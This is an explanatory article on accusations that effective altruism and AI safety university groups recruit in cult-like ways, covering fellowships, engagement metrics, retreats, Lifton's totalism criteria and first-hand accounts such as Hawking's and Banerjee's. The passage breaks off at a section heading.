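# Concerns about cult-like dynamics in effective altruism and AI safety student groups

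## What do these student groups do, and what does "cult-like" mean?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then do it. It took shape in Oxford around 2010, and its early advice was mostly about giving money to the charities that save the most lives per pound. Members also compare problems, such as malaria, factory farming and engineered pandemics, to judge where one more person or pound would help most, which they call cause prioritization. This has led many of them to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and from there to a focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including extinction or loss of control. Many people who do that work don't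 call themselves effective altruists, but EA supplied much of the field's early money and many of its recruits.

Effective altruism and AI safety both have student groups at universities. In 2022 and 2023, some students and some organizers complained that the groups' recruiting resembled a cult's. They pointed to scripted talks, recorded private meetings, weekend retreats, insider language and warnings of catastrophe. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what happens to students who join and on the harder question of what "cult" means.

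### From the freshers' fair to the organizing team

Leila, an invented student, is in the first week of an economics degree. At the freshers' fair she stops at a stall because people there are giving away books and asking passers-by what they want to do with their careers. The organizers chose that question deliberately. The organizer who rebuilt Stanford's group from 2019 writes in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (SERI is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a sister project) that students respond much better to talk of careers than of donations, because many have little money to give and most are trying to decide what to do with their lives.

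Leila leaves her email address and goes to an introductory talk, where she hears that some ways of helping people do vastly more than others. Afterwards an organizer invites her to a one-on-one, a private conversation between an organizer or experienced member and a newer one. Half an hour in a café is typical. The organizer asks what she cares about, answers questions and later sends her things to read. (Organizers learn to make clear in the invitation that it is not a date.)

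The next step is the introductory fellowship, a discussion course that usually lasts about eight weeks, with readings before each meeting. Stanford's organizers first ran it as one big weekly discussion of 15 to 20 students, with catered food. Only one student got more involved afterwards, mostly through friendship with an organizer. After they switched to small groups, with two to five students for each organizer, *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* reports that 5 to 10 students regularly asked to do more, and one to three each quarter became highly engaged organizers. This is one organizer's own count at one university, but his conclusion that personal contact accounts for much of students' deeper involvement spread widely.

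If Leila had signed up with an AI safety group, she would probably have taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Each week, the course involved about two and a half hours of reading and an hour and a half of discussion in groups of four to six.

After the course, there are fewer people and they see more of each other. At Stanford, the next steps were a second, deeper reading course and a scheme for befriending older members, followed by career planning, more one-on-ones and finally a place on the board. Members had a default time and dining hall for lunch every day, and some lived together. At some point Leila goes to EA Global, the movement's main conference, or to one of its regional versions, called EAGx. She might instead go on a retreat, a residential event of two or more days with talks, one-on-ones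 and social time. By the following autumn she is an organizer, possibly with a stipend, and staffs the stall herself.

Most students who take the free book never get this far. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which trains and supports EA university groups, collected figures from the 63 groups in its autumn 2022 training round. According to CEA's *Retrospective*, almost 4,000 people had attended the groups' events over a year, almost 700 (about one in six) had completed an introductory fellowship, and 250 had gone to an EA Global or EAGx. Many people who start a course also drop out. *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) reports that about 67% of participants in CEA's online version attended at least seven of the eight sessions.

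### Why students, and why a few of them

McCurdy (2022), in *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers*, presents the case for university recruiting that CEA taught to people starting groups. University is often the first time people think seriously about their priorities in life. They also form a peer group there, and many make lifelong friends. Students can also change direction far more easily than people ten years into a career.

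The Stanford organizer added a multiplier argument. A working life is about 80,000 hours, and persuading someone to switch to a high-impact career takes far less than that. An organizer who persuades one person therefore doubles her effect, and after ten she has done more than she could have through her own work alone. This only holds if the recruits would not have switched anyway, and if their new careers are as valuable as the movement thinks. He also argued that causes such as existential risk needed dedicated people more than money.

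Some evidence suggests that the groups steer careers. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that looks for students to found new AI safety groups, cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks in which university groups were the most common influence on their careers. Because the survey covered only people who ended up in the field, it can't show how many students went through a group without it influencing their careers.

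The second step in the reasoning, which matters more for the later complaints, is that organizers did not think all members were worth the same amount of effort. McCurdy tells them that a person who dedicates a career to a carefully chosen cause is likely to have "orders of magnitude" more impact than one who only shifts some donations, and recommends that they divide their time in proportion. If the difference is two orders of magnitude, one committed member has as much impact as a hundred mildly interested ones. By that reasoning, an organizer with ten spare hours a week should spend nearly all of them on the two or three students who seem most likely to dedicate their careers to such a cause. The ratio is an unmeasured judgment, but the advice follows directly from it.

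Student groups counted their "highly engaged EAs", or HEAs, on the reasoning that a few committed people matter most. An HEA is someone strongly committed to EA who bases major decisions, especially about career, on its ideas. *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* recommends using the number of HEAs as a proxy for how much good a group does.

CEA knew this measure was loose. In the autumn 2022 round, organizers of 27 groups told CEA that a combined total of 104 to 119 members qualified, of whom 55 to 66 had become highly engaged that semester. CEA thought the organizers were probably overcounting. Its own "very, very rough" guess was that 15 to 25 would not have become highly engaged without their group. Its staff also complained that the definition did not specify which actions were significant, that organizers interpreted it in very different ways, and that it did not measure a group's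 atmosphere.

For a census of groups that December, CEA used a separate label, "engaged EA", which seems stricter. To qualify, a member had to have spent at least 100 hours on EA content and been in contact with the group at least twice in the past year. EA ideas must also have played a major part in a concrete step, such as choosing a degree, applying for a particular job or taking the Giving What We Can pledge (a promise to give away a tenth of one's income). The median group reported six such people, up from two in 2020.

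The older label, "highly engaged," is still used despite criticism. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports about 275 highly engaged members in 2025 at the groups in CEA's main support program, up from about 200 the year before.

Attendance is a poor measure of a group's success because, as McCurdy points out, anyone can raise it with free snacks. The number of committed people is much harder to inflate that way. But counting them, unlike counting attendance, gives the organizer a stake in what each newcomer ends up believing.

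### The boom of 2021 and 2022

To make starting a group easier, CEA's University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP) gave new organizers regular calls with a mentor, a sample semester schedule, coaching in how to run a stall, help with a first fellowship, a stipend, and money for expenses. Rothman and Gledhill report 7 groups in the autumn 2021 pilot and 30 the following spring. In mid-2022, 97 universities applied, and CEA put 81 through a two-week starter course that summer. CEA later admitted that it had missed deadlines and may have encouraged a few groups whose organizers did not yet know enough about EA to run one. It still thought that moving fast had been right on balance.

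Funding also grew. Of the 17 universities CEA had chosen to focus on, 13 had funding for a part-time or full-time organizer in the 2021–2022 school year, up from 6 the year before. By December 2022, the number of EA university groups had roughly doubled in two years. CEA credited UGAP and the new funding, which seems right, though its census could only show that the growth coincided with them.

AI safety groups were starting to split off from EA groups at this time. In the spring of 2022, at least nine universities ran the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, mostly through their EA groups. By the summer, at least 16 groups had substantial AI safety programs, and by November about 30 did. A separate name was useful because "effective altruism" means nothing to most computer science students. At Georgia Tech, about 30 of the 33 people who took the AI safety course had no previous involvement with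 the EA group that ran it.

Then, in November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and one of the movement's largest donors lost their fortune. The next UGAP round had 27 groups. In late 2023 CEA merged the program into a broader one for new and established groups and stopped guaranteeing stipends to new organizers. It also spun off its support for AI safety groups into a new organization, Kairos.

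In the most recent full census of EA groups, in December 2022, CEA counted 150 active university groups, plus 25 that served both a city and its university. This was an undercount, since an estimated 63 active groups of all kinds did not reply. A narrower count from 2026 covers only groups in CEA's support program. It included 72 university groups, and CEA was interviewing organizers for more.

There is no worldwide census of AI safety groups, but the AI Safety Seeding Initiative found in 2026 that 37 of the top 100 US universities had one. It is fairly clear that the number of groups is growing. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of student organizers, was handing its funding for AI safety organizers to Kairos. A year later, Kairos reported that its program had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over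 100.

### What people mean by a cult

Sociologists of religion once used "cult" as a technical term for a small, loosely organized group with beliefs outside the established churches. Since 1978, when more than 900 people died at the Peoples Temple settlement of Jonestown in Guyana, the word has mostly suggested deceit, captivity and danger instead. In *Definitions of Cult*, the sociologist James T. Richardson (1993) urged his colleagues to give it up because the hostile popular meaning had overwhelmed the scholarly one. Many now write "new religious movement", partly out of courtesy and partly because calling a group a cult judges it before examining what it does.

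Asking about particular practices is more useful, and the best-known list of them comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s, he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist program for remaking people's beliefs. Most of the Westerners had gone through it in prison, and most of the Chinese in universities and special "revolutionary colleges". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he described eight features of these environments.

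Lifton listed "milieu control", or control of a person's surroundings, first and thought that everything else depended on it. The people in charge control what members see, hear, read and write, and whom they talk to. If they succeed, they also influence how members think privately, because members have no outside information and no time alone to test what they are told. A busy schedule or a remote location does not amount to milieu control if members can still check what they are told.

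"Loading the language" is the feature people quote most often, usually for Lifton's phrase "thought-terminating cliché". His example was "bourgeois mentality", which people under thought reform could use to dismiss someone's wish to express himself, explore another idea, or find balance in his political judgments. Lifton granted that every group has some language of this kind. Jargon mostly helps surgeons and sailors think faster about their work, but a phrase becomes harmful when it ends a discussion that somebody still needs to have.

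Lifton's list covers the treatment of doubters under three headings. Under "sacred science", the group holds its basic doctrine beyond question and also claims scientific authority for it, so it sees doubters as both irreverent and unscientific. "Doctrine over person" means that when someone's own experience contradicts the doctrine, the group puts the doctrine first and treats the doubt as a symptom of something wrong with the person. The harshest is the "dispensing of existence", in which the group decides who has a right to exist. This could be literal in a Chinese prison, but in milder settings it means that the group treats outsiders, and above all former members, as if they don't matter.

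One of the three remaining features is "mystical manipulation", in which leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous to members. The "demand for purity" divides the world into pure and impure and keeps members permanently guilty about falling short. The "cult of confession" requires them to expose their faults to the group.

Lifton did not think that any environment was completely totalist, and he thought that many fairly moderate ones showed some of the signs. So finding one feature on the list in a student group is only weak evidence that the group is cult-like. The term "cult-like" also covers at least three different accusations, which need different evidence.

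The mildest concern is that the groups look like cults to outsiders. They see young people who eat together every day, use jargon nobody else understands, talk about the end of the world and rearrange their careers around it. That description may be accurate, but much of it would also fit a monastery or a political campaign. The impression can put off potential recruits whether or not anything bad is going on inside the group.

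People who complain about technique are making a stronger claim, that organizers try to influence people by means other than good reasons. Organizers might schedule when to flatter a newcomer, hide the purpose of a meeting, or respond to an objection by attributing it to the objector's psychology. Training documents and testimony from people who were present can establish this without proof that the methods worked.

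Control is the most serious of the three charges. It concerns effects on members, who cannot readily disagree, keep up outside friendships, or leave. The most important witnesses are therefore people who doubted or left, and a script for an introductory talk is not evidence either way. Technique does not always produce control, even in groups widely called cults. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, which newspapers of the time routinely accused of brainwashing. Its residential workshops had long days of lectures and much warm attention from members, but about nine in ten attendees did not join.

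## Why were some students put off by the recruiting?

Organizers seldom find out why a student who takes a free book from an EA stall never comes back. In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Theo Hawking (2022) explained to them why he and several of his friends had stayed away.

One student was put off by his university's EA group even though he had known about EA for years before he arrived and had read much of the online writing on rationality that its members admire. The group advertised that newcomers could book a walk with a committee member, who would talk to them about EA and give them career advice. The offer felt wrong to him. Every student society was trying to seem friendly, but this one seemed to be trying too hard, and it reminded him of student religious groups. When he asked around, people told him confidently that EA wanted to trick him into signing away his future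 income in return for acceptance into the group, so he kept his distance. He came round later through older members who reasoned well and never tried to convert him, and he was fairly sure this would have happened sooner if he had not met EA at university first.

### Scripts, databases and free books

The friends' reasons differ more than the word "cult" suggests. One woman went to an introductory talk, liked the ideas, and still asks herself what an effective altruist would do when she faces a big ethical question. She now has a career that 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organization, rates as highly as any for direct impact. But she got the sense that she couldn't half-join, so she didn't join. A friend at another university took the introductory fellowship, where the organizers invited criticism in the first session. They thanked him for his, gave no satisfying answer, and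 built the rest of the course on the claims he had disputed. A statistician who plans to give to charity calls EA a cult quite freely, though as far as Hawking knew he had never been to one of its events. (Nothing put the last friend off. She works on a problem the movement cares about and simply never came across an event in her area.)

Hawking objected most to recruiting that seemed designed to convert people. Some organizers introduced EA by reading from a script. Some recorded details of private conversations in a sales-style contact database without asking the students first. One friend said he would "run far" from almost anyone who tried to get him into a group by reciting someone else's speech. One organizer admitted that they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher.

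This remark about a wish comes from one person and is reported secondhand, but the wish isn't surprising in anyone who really believed the multiplier argument for recruiting.

A commenter with about five years in community organizing, some of them spent running sorority recruitment, replied that these methods are ordinary. Organizers of all kinds script their one-on-ones, keep contact databases, ask new members to lead early, and judge themselves by how many people join. The commenter granted that the methods are salesy and thought EA groups used them badly. Asking students to change careers based on unusual beliefs, without a clear offer in return, makes the problem worse.

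The comparison with sororities is a good answer to anyone who thinks scripts and databases are signs of a cult. It is a weaker answer to Hawking's complaint, because EA groups promise to help people reason for themselves, and people don't join a sorority to find out whether its claims are true. It also doesn't excuse keeping notes on a private conversation without permission.

The approach could also put off the recruiters. In 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's EA club, describes the mentors she met through CEA as "proselytize-y". The club's stated purpose was to introduce students to ideas, but she found it hard to do that without also telling them to choose careers that fit those ideas. She found EA interesting but quit because she disliked "how instrumental I felt".

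Free books also drew complaints. In the comments on Hawking's post, someone who had worked for EA London in 2018 recalled a complaint that the free books made the group look like a cult and were like free Bibles. An organizer in Cambridge had heard that the books felt like doctrine to outsiders because long-standing members had written them. Another commenter thought the worry was overblown, having collected more than 50 free books at college events, including the complete works of John Stuart Mill and Adam Smith. Somebody else pointed out that a free copy of Adam Smith doesn't usually come with the message that it will explain what is really important. A Boston group lends its books instead, which costs less and implies that readers will eventually finish with them.

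One defender of the groups thought some suspicion was reasonable and would never go away. The defender said that people who find the books and career talk creepy are "basically correct" to suspect that a group that puts a lot into them also wants a lot from them.

### Alice, Bob and the people nobody hears from

Hawking thought this kind of recruiting was also changing what sort of person joined the groups, and he described how that could happen. Such a change would be a more serious problem than losing a few members.

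The problem starts with counting highly engaged members. The people who set the movement's strategy wanted it to grow, but they also assumed its members would keep reasoning well. A student who has been at university for a year or so misses that assumption and hears only that more highly engaged members means success. Hawking cited Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

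Two hypothetical students, Alice and Bob, come to the first session of a fellowship. Alice has argued with communists, crypto enthusiasts and people on the far right. She expects organizers to have arguments, borrowed from professors, that she can't answer on the spot, so she doesn't take her own silence as proof that they are right. She disputes some assumptions, and is unimpressed when the facilitators thank her and carry on as before. Bob arrives at university feeling aimless and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do with his life. The arguments overwhelm him. He isn't sure how he would know if they were wrong, and he rather wants them to be right, because then he would have important work and a close group of friends.

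An organizer with a few free hours will get a highly engaged member much sooner by talking to Bob. In a year or two, Bob is an organizer too, and he looks for people who respond as he did. Hawking imagined an organizer who produces ten highly engaged members in a year, two of whom can take over the job. If each successor does the same and everyone organizes for only one year, 16 organizers will be bringing in 160 people in the fifth year. By then, a small bias in whom the first organizer talked to could have shaped much of the movement.

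Nobody corrects the bias, because Alice doesn't explain why she left. She has no obligation to the group, and if an organizer asks, the easiest reply is a vague one that ends the conversation. The organizer also never meets the friends she warns away from the group.

Hawking thought the movement was losing the people it most needed. Its leaders had recently ranked the skills they were short of, with government and policy expertise first and technical expertise in AI sixth, behind management, setting priorities, founding organizations and emotional intelligence. He suspected that people who are good at several of these things are slower to adopt a new worldview. But he thought counting committed people made sense for AI safety, where one person doing the work is worth more than a hundred who only approve of it.

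He had come across the scripts and databases, he had heard the organizer's admission, and his friend had been through something very like Alice's first session. The rest of his account is conjecture. He called the model speculative, and wrote that he had noticed "little traces" of damage to the movement's reasoning but couldn't yet claim with confidence that it was happening. He also argued that if the groups were driving away the best people, everything might look much as it does now. That's true, and it's a good reason to ask the people who left, but everything might also look this way if the groups weren't driving the best people away.

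One commenter made a similar point with two hypothetical people, Cindy and Dennis. EA attracts Cindy because she is independent-minded and sceptical, while Dennis, who is aimless, wanders off to another stall. Hawking's evidence doesn't show that people like Alice and Bob are more common than people like Cindy and Dennis.

The longest reply came from James of the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops on existential risk for students. He agreed that organizers spend too much time on people who already agree with them, but he doubted that counting engaged members was the cause. Most organizers have a few hours a week between their courses, and it is easier to talk to someone friendly than to someone with objections. The groups he knew were small and somewhat chaotic, and he didn't think they were much good at maximizing anything. Another commenter, who had recently talked to organizers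 at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Penn and Columbia, reported that they knew the limits of counting engaged members and cared more about whether members went on to do good research or start useful projects.

The two explanations call for opposite remedies. James concluded that the groups needed more resources, so that organizers would have time for Alice. If Hawking is right, more money without a change of goal would just help the groups recruit more people like Bob, faster. Both could be partly right, and neither man had data to settle it. But CEA was telling new organizers to divide their time according to how much impact each member was likely to have, so the narrow focus was at least partly policy. It is harder to tell whether organizers mistook quick agreement for promise.

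### "Cult" at the freshers' fair

The best-known number in the argument comes from the Cambridge organizer, who had been involved there since 2015 and said he heard the cult criticism all the time. At that year's freshers' fair, a related group that didn't use the EA name happened to have a table just past the EA one. People at that table overheard about ten groups of three, who had just left the EA stall, saying they thought EA was a cult. Between 2,000 and 3,000 people attended the fair, so he estimated that 1 to 2 percent of them had been overheard saying this.

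That figure doesn't show how common the view was. The thirty are people who happened to voice it where someone interested could hear, so students who thought the same but kept quiet are missing. In a group of three, one may have said "cult" while the other two nodded politely. The denominator is a bigger problem because it includes everyone at the fair, and most of them may never have stopped at the EA stall. If 300 did, the thirty would be one in ten of them.

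The stall may not have caused the impression either. The organizer later added that many of the students had probably come across EA before. He thought that gossip about the movement had until recently died out faster than it spread, but that enough people had now met EA for this to change. Hawking had heard the rumor before he met the group. Dave Banerjee writes in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) that he, too, heard as a freshman that Columbia's club was a cult, and went along because the rumor intrigued him.

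One commenter didn't want to draw many lessons from "a few 18 year olds" who had spent a few minutes at a fair, and preferred criticism from people who shared the movement's goals and had thought hard about it before deciding not to join. The Cambridge organizer replied that many of these eighteen-year-olds would go on to be influential, and that it would be a shame to lose them over recruiting style when they didn't object to the ideas. Both have a point. Students walking past a stall don't know how a group treats its members, so their remarks are not evidence that it controls them. The remarks are good evidence of the first impression the group makes, but there are too few of them to conclude much.

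People may also be wrong about their own reasons. A data scientist in her thirties, who had come to EA through her partner, suspected that people who blamed the books and pledges were giving convenient excuses, because people who have lost interest don't put much effort into working out why. She herself hesitated because the members all seemed to be young, to come from the same prestigious universities, to have read the same things and, lately, to rank AI safety first. If she was right, a group could drop its scripts and lend books instead of giving them away, and still put off people like her.

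### Stanford AI Alignment's funnel

AI safety groups were less open to the objection that they asked students to take on a whole philosophy of how to live, since a student can worry about AI without one. But they recruited in much the same way as effective altruism groups, and in July 2023 the Washington Post published an unflattering account by Nitasha Tiku. Her main example was Stanford AI Alignment, which a student named Gabriel Mukobi had announced the previous summer.

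Tiku took her most damaging material from Mukobi's announcement. He planned to recruit broadly and "funnel" the most promising students into a pipeline. To protect its reputation, the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". In September 2022 he emailed Stanford's student lists about a seminar that counted for course credit. He wrote that if programmers could give future AI systems human values, the result might be "an amazing world free from diseases, poverty, and suffering", but that failure could mean human extinction. He offered free boba tea to anyone who came to the half-hour introduction, but did not mention EA or longtermism.

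When Mukobi heard that some people found the movement cultish, he said he understood the concerns. Tiku reported nothing else from his answer, but added that the Global Challenges Project tells visitors to its homepage that they are right to be skeptical.

The funnel is a reading group. In *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi expected a significant number of students to leave at that stage, mostly because they would discover they didn't want to work in AI safety. He thought this was fine and didn't want to force anyone into an unsuitable career. His line about professors also sounds less sinister in full. He meant to hold off until the group had a better reputation, and in the meantime still planned to ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes.

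Other parts of the plan support the critics better than anything Tiku quoted. Mukobi described the audience at the introductory session as "captive with free food and books for an hour", presumably as a joke. Students who finished the reading group and seemed promising to the organizers would become Core Members, and the group would do everything it could to get them jobs in the field. He estimated that four organizers, each working ten hours a week, could support 64 students in reading groups and 20 Core Members. He planned to measure success mainly by how many students ended up in useful alignment careers because of the group, though he also wanted to judge how good they were at the work.

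Mukobi worried about losing promising people, and listed the reasons they might drop out: feeling they didn't belong, being too busy, getting bored, or forgetting to do the readings. To prevent this, he proposed reminders, snacks, and a shared spreadsheet where students could see each other's questions. He didn't list Alice's reason, which was an objection that nobody answered.

Leaving EA out of the emails was deliberate. Stanford's EA organizers had set up the new group partly to reach students "without the direct EA association", because some people who would be good at AI safety found EA off-putting. Mukobi argued, correctly, that the work doesn't require an EA mindset. Students who learned only later that EA organizers had started the group might still feel that someone should have told them.

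All of this is what Mukobi intended in the summer of 2022. By June 2023 he had added a note that the group had "diverged significantly" from some of the plan, so the plan is weaker evidence of what Stanford students experienced.

### Up to $80,000 a year

Tiku reported that an undergraduate on Open Philanthropy's fellowship for student organizers could earn up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 toward health insurance, and that a group could get as much as $100,000 a year for its expenses. She also reported that the foundation had spent nearly half a billion dollars to build up a supply of people to work on the dangers of AI.

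Aaron Gertler, who worked for Open Philanthropy, replied in the comments on *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023). He didn't dispute the figures but added context. The $80,000 was a full-time rate for someone who took a gap year to organize in an expensive city, and most organizers got much less. The half billion covered eight years of spending on AI, if that includes EA and existential risk work. Less than 5 percent of it had gone to student activities, which is at most about $25 million, or some $3 million a year. He gave one organizer's list as a typical group budget: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat, or $7,500 in total.

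This is a fair correction, although Open Philanthropy picked the example, and the list leaves out any pay the organizers received, for which Gertler gave no average. Even a modest stipend is unusual for running a student club, and it gives a wary newcomer one more reason to wonder why an organizer is so interested in her career. At the end of 2024, the foundation stopped paying undergraduates to organize, a change Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*. It kept paying graduate students who ran groups outside EA, on the grounds that paying them for their time was less unconventional.

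### What the professors thought

Paul Edwards, who helped design Stanford's freshman course on human extinction, had a different objection. He told Tiku that the online forums where AI safety people shared their work amounted to "an alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". He found the writing very readable, but contributors revised it in response to one another's comments, and experts outside the forums never vetted it. His colleague Steve Luby was more sympathetic to the arguments and said that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. The phrase comes from the poisoned drink at Jonestown.

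Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) made Edwards's point more systematically in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They looked at web forums and career advising, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforced each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits them with identifying close-knit networks and shared jargon as sources of the community's influence, and the risk that everyone will come to think alike.

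That resembles Hawking's worry about Bob, but at a higher level. If the people who recruit newcomers also decide what counts as good research, a sceptic who leaves during recruitment isn't there to object when research is judged. But the researchers did not set out to analyze student groups. Their paper opens with an undergraduate who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a tech company, but she is hypothetical, like Alice.

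Some organizers saw that their groups could put people off. *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be* includes the worry that AI safety student groups could annoy professors and make the whole field less credible.

Professors have since become more interested in AI safety. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from around the end of 2025, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that until quite recently most academics regarded the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", but she also calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The article still criticizes the field for being closed, and that criticism deserves some extra weight because the magazine's main funder, Coefficient Giving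 (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds much of the field.

Brian Berkey, a Wharton professor who has given money to the global poor since he was a student, told 34th Street Magazine that he thinks the risks are rightly getting more attention. But he fears that EA's turn toward AI will limit it to a narrow circle of people when it could have been a broad movement.

At Georgia Tech, on the other hand, the associate dean for research in computing has praised the student AI safety group for putting the university at the forefront of the debate. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student, calls the group "a third lab" and has recruited many undergraduates from it for his projects. Universities tend to speak well of their own students, but Matlin presumably wouldn't keep recruiting from the group if he thought it had ruined their judgment.

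## Do retreats and warnings of catastrophe persuade by argument or by pressure?

A retreat is harder for a student to walk away from than a stall at the freshers' fair, because she is away from campus for days, often with people who are more committed than she is. Some organizers valued retreats because they gave students this extended time away with committed people.

In April 2022 Trevor Levin, a Harvard organizer, urged university groups to make retreats a top priority, perhaps the top one. In one-on-ones, he kept hearing from people who had thought EA's ideas were basically right but carried on with other work until they went on a retreat and changed their plans. Levin thought this happened because introductory courses feel too much like class, where students are used to discussing ideas without acting on them, and because high-achieving students choose careers to fit their idea of who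 they are. He had thought of himself as a public policy generalist, and needed to feel safe before he could give that up.

Levin therefore advised that newcomers make up less than half of the group and that everyone stay at least one night, preferably two. He also recommended plenty of time for one-on-ones and walks, ideally somewhere with a visible horizon. A commenter asked whether a few walks around campus would have most of the same effect. Levin thought not, because they lacked the sustained contact of "a self-contained social world".

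The same commenter asked how many people changed their plans. Levin guessed, without much confidence, that the typical attendee gets slightly more interested in EA and that 5 to 10 percent change their priorities sharply, which would be two or three of the roughly 32 people at Harvard's spring retreat. Such a person might arrive thinking that EA is a good way to approach climate policy and leave worried about human extinction. Levin's own plans had shifted after two retreats, first toward community building and then from biosecurity toward AI policy or work on the movement itself.

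People put off thinking about their careers, and a free weekend with well-informed company is a reasonable way to get them started. But most of what Levin recommended, including a committed majority, a beautiful setting and two nights away from everyone else, would work equally well for a false idea such as astrology.

### A better word for it

A month later, organizers were arguing about whether to keep the word "retreat". In *Should we call them something other than retreats?*, Rockwell (2022) worried that it suggested luxury, made friends think she was on vacation, and brought religious retreats to mind, which might add to the "cult" vibes. Commenters proposed "workshop", "summit", "conference" and "intensive". One rejected "seminar" as too religious, until someone pointed out that he was probably thinking of the Spanish *seminario*, which can also mean a college for priests.

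One commenter thought everybody was overthinking the name. Another replied that retreats were probably among the most cult-like-looking things in EA, so an easy improvement in public relations was worth making. The keenest supporter of "summit" thought students weren't ambitious enough and wanted a grander word to make them take themselves more seriously. Hardly anyone in the thread asked whether the events deserved to be associated with cults.

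### Banerjee's conversion

Dave Banerjee had heard a rumor that Columbia's group was a cult, but it only made him curious. A friend taking the group's introductory fellowship told him each week what he had learned, and Banerjee took the course himself in the spring. He loved it and felt he had found people who cared about improving the world, at a university with what he called a sellout culture. When he asked how to get more involved, the organizers told him about EA Global in San Francisco and a retreat for longtermist community builders. He flew out to both three months after getting involved.

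*University EA Groups Need Fixing* describes its author's experience of a conference and a retreat. He enjoyed the conference, where he had about thirty one-on-one conversations and felt safe and welcome. At the retreat he was lost. People talked about strange ideas he knew nothing about, and he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". After each conversation he knew he shouldn't change his mind much, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home a longtermist who put AI safety first.

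He decided that he "got duped" only after several months and after rereading some well-known criticisms of EA, including *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*. By then he had noticed that people in the movement approved when he said he cared about AI safety and didn't ask why, but that he had to explain himself when he said he might not be a longtermist.

Meanwhile Banerjee had become president of the Columbia group. In the last week of a fellowship he was leading, he asked the five participants which problem they thought most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety, though neither of the last two had a background in AI. Banerjee spent his time pushing those two toward conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and never followed up with the other three. He also hosted a retreat for new members from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and Penn, partly because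 he thought all good organizers did. It convinced none of them to take EA seriously, and he felt he had failed. He stepped down after a year and left the movement in August 2023, though he liked the Columbia organizers and planned to keep spending time with them.

Banerjee thought retreats disabled people's "epistemic immune system". He argued that newcomers are in an unfamiliar place, where disagreeing with an organizer means drawing attention to themselves. For five days they hear confident claims about subjects they don't know. They can't go to their rooms and read the counterarguments, because they are there to meet people, so they end up trusting whoever is talking. Anyone who checks the claims afterwards starts out believing them too strongly. He also quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks that acting on surprising arguments should be the last skill people learn, after they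 can tell which arguments are good.

Banerjee's parody of the introductory fellowship makes a related complaint. In the first three weeks, students learn that they can change the world, that some charities are far better than others, and that animals deserve empathy. In week four they hear that the world might end, which is more serious than anything they have heard before. Week five covers longtermism, and the facilitator tells students who find it weird to take ideas more seriously. In week six they hear that AI is going to kill everyone. In week seven students give their own views, and the facilitator lectures anyone who criticizes EA. Then they all go to a conference, a retreat or the San Francisco Bay Area.

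He admitted he was exaggerating, but thought this was close to what happened under a new and excited organizer. Students who found weeks four to six convincing stayed, and those who preferred global health or animals might conclude that the group had no place for them. After a few years, almost everyone in the group would be worried about extinction.

His own caveats weaken the case for pressure. He knew Columbia's group best and others mostly through conversations with organizers. He suspected he was overestimating facilitators' influence, since people who became highly engaged had usually held similar views before they arrived. If so, the fellowship mostly identifies students who already agree and changes few minds. He also thought AI safety might be the most important problem.

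The retreat that converted nobody is also hard to explain with Levin's theory, because it too took students out of their routine. One difference is that everyone invited was new, whereas Levin wanted newcomers to be a minority. This fits an explanation by social pressure, since there was no committed majority to agree with, but it fits an explanation by argument equally well, since newcomers don't know the arguments.

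### Thirty people who agree

Hearing many people agree is evidence, and its strength depends on how they came to agree. Suppose a student gives a claim a 5% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 19), then hears thirty people endorse it. Each endorsement is weak evidence, 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

If the thirty made up their minds independently, she should multiply her odds by 1.2 thirty times, or by about 237. Her odds are then roughly 12.5 to 1, which is a belief of about 93%. If all thirty are repeating one source, she has heard only one endorsement, and her belief should rise only to about 6%. If there are five independent sources among them, it should rise to about 12%.

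On a retreat it is hard for her to tell these cases apart. People who took the same course and follow the same few writers are probably much closer to one source than to thirty. And if the organizers invited them *because* they held the view, she would have heard thirty endorsements whether it was true or not, and should stay at 5%. (This only concerns endorsements. One person with a good argument that she can check might rightly move her further than all thirty.)

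Banerjee more or less knew this, since he told himself after each conversation not to change his mind much, but thirty small changes can still add up to a conversion.

### The replies

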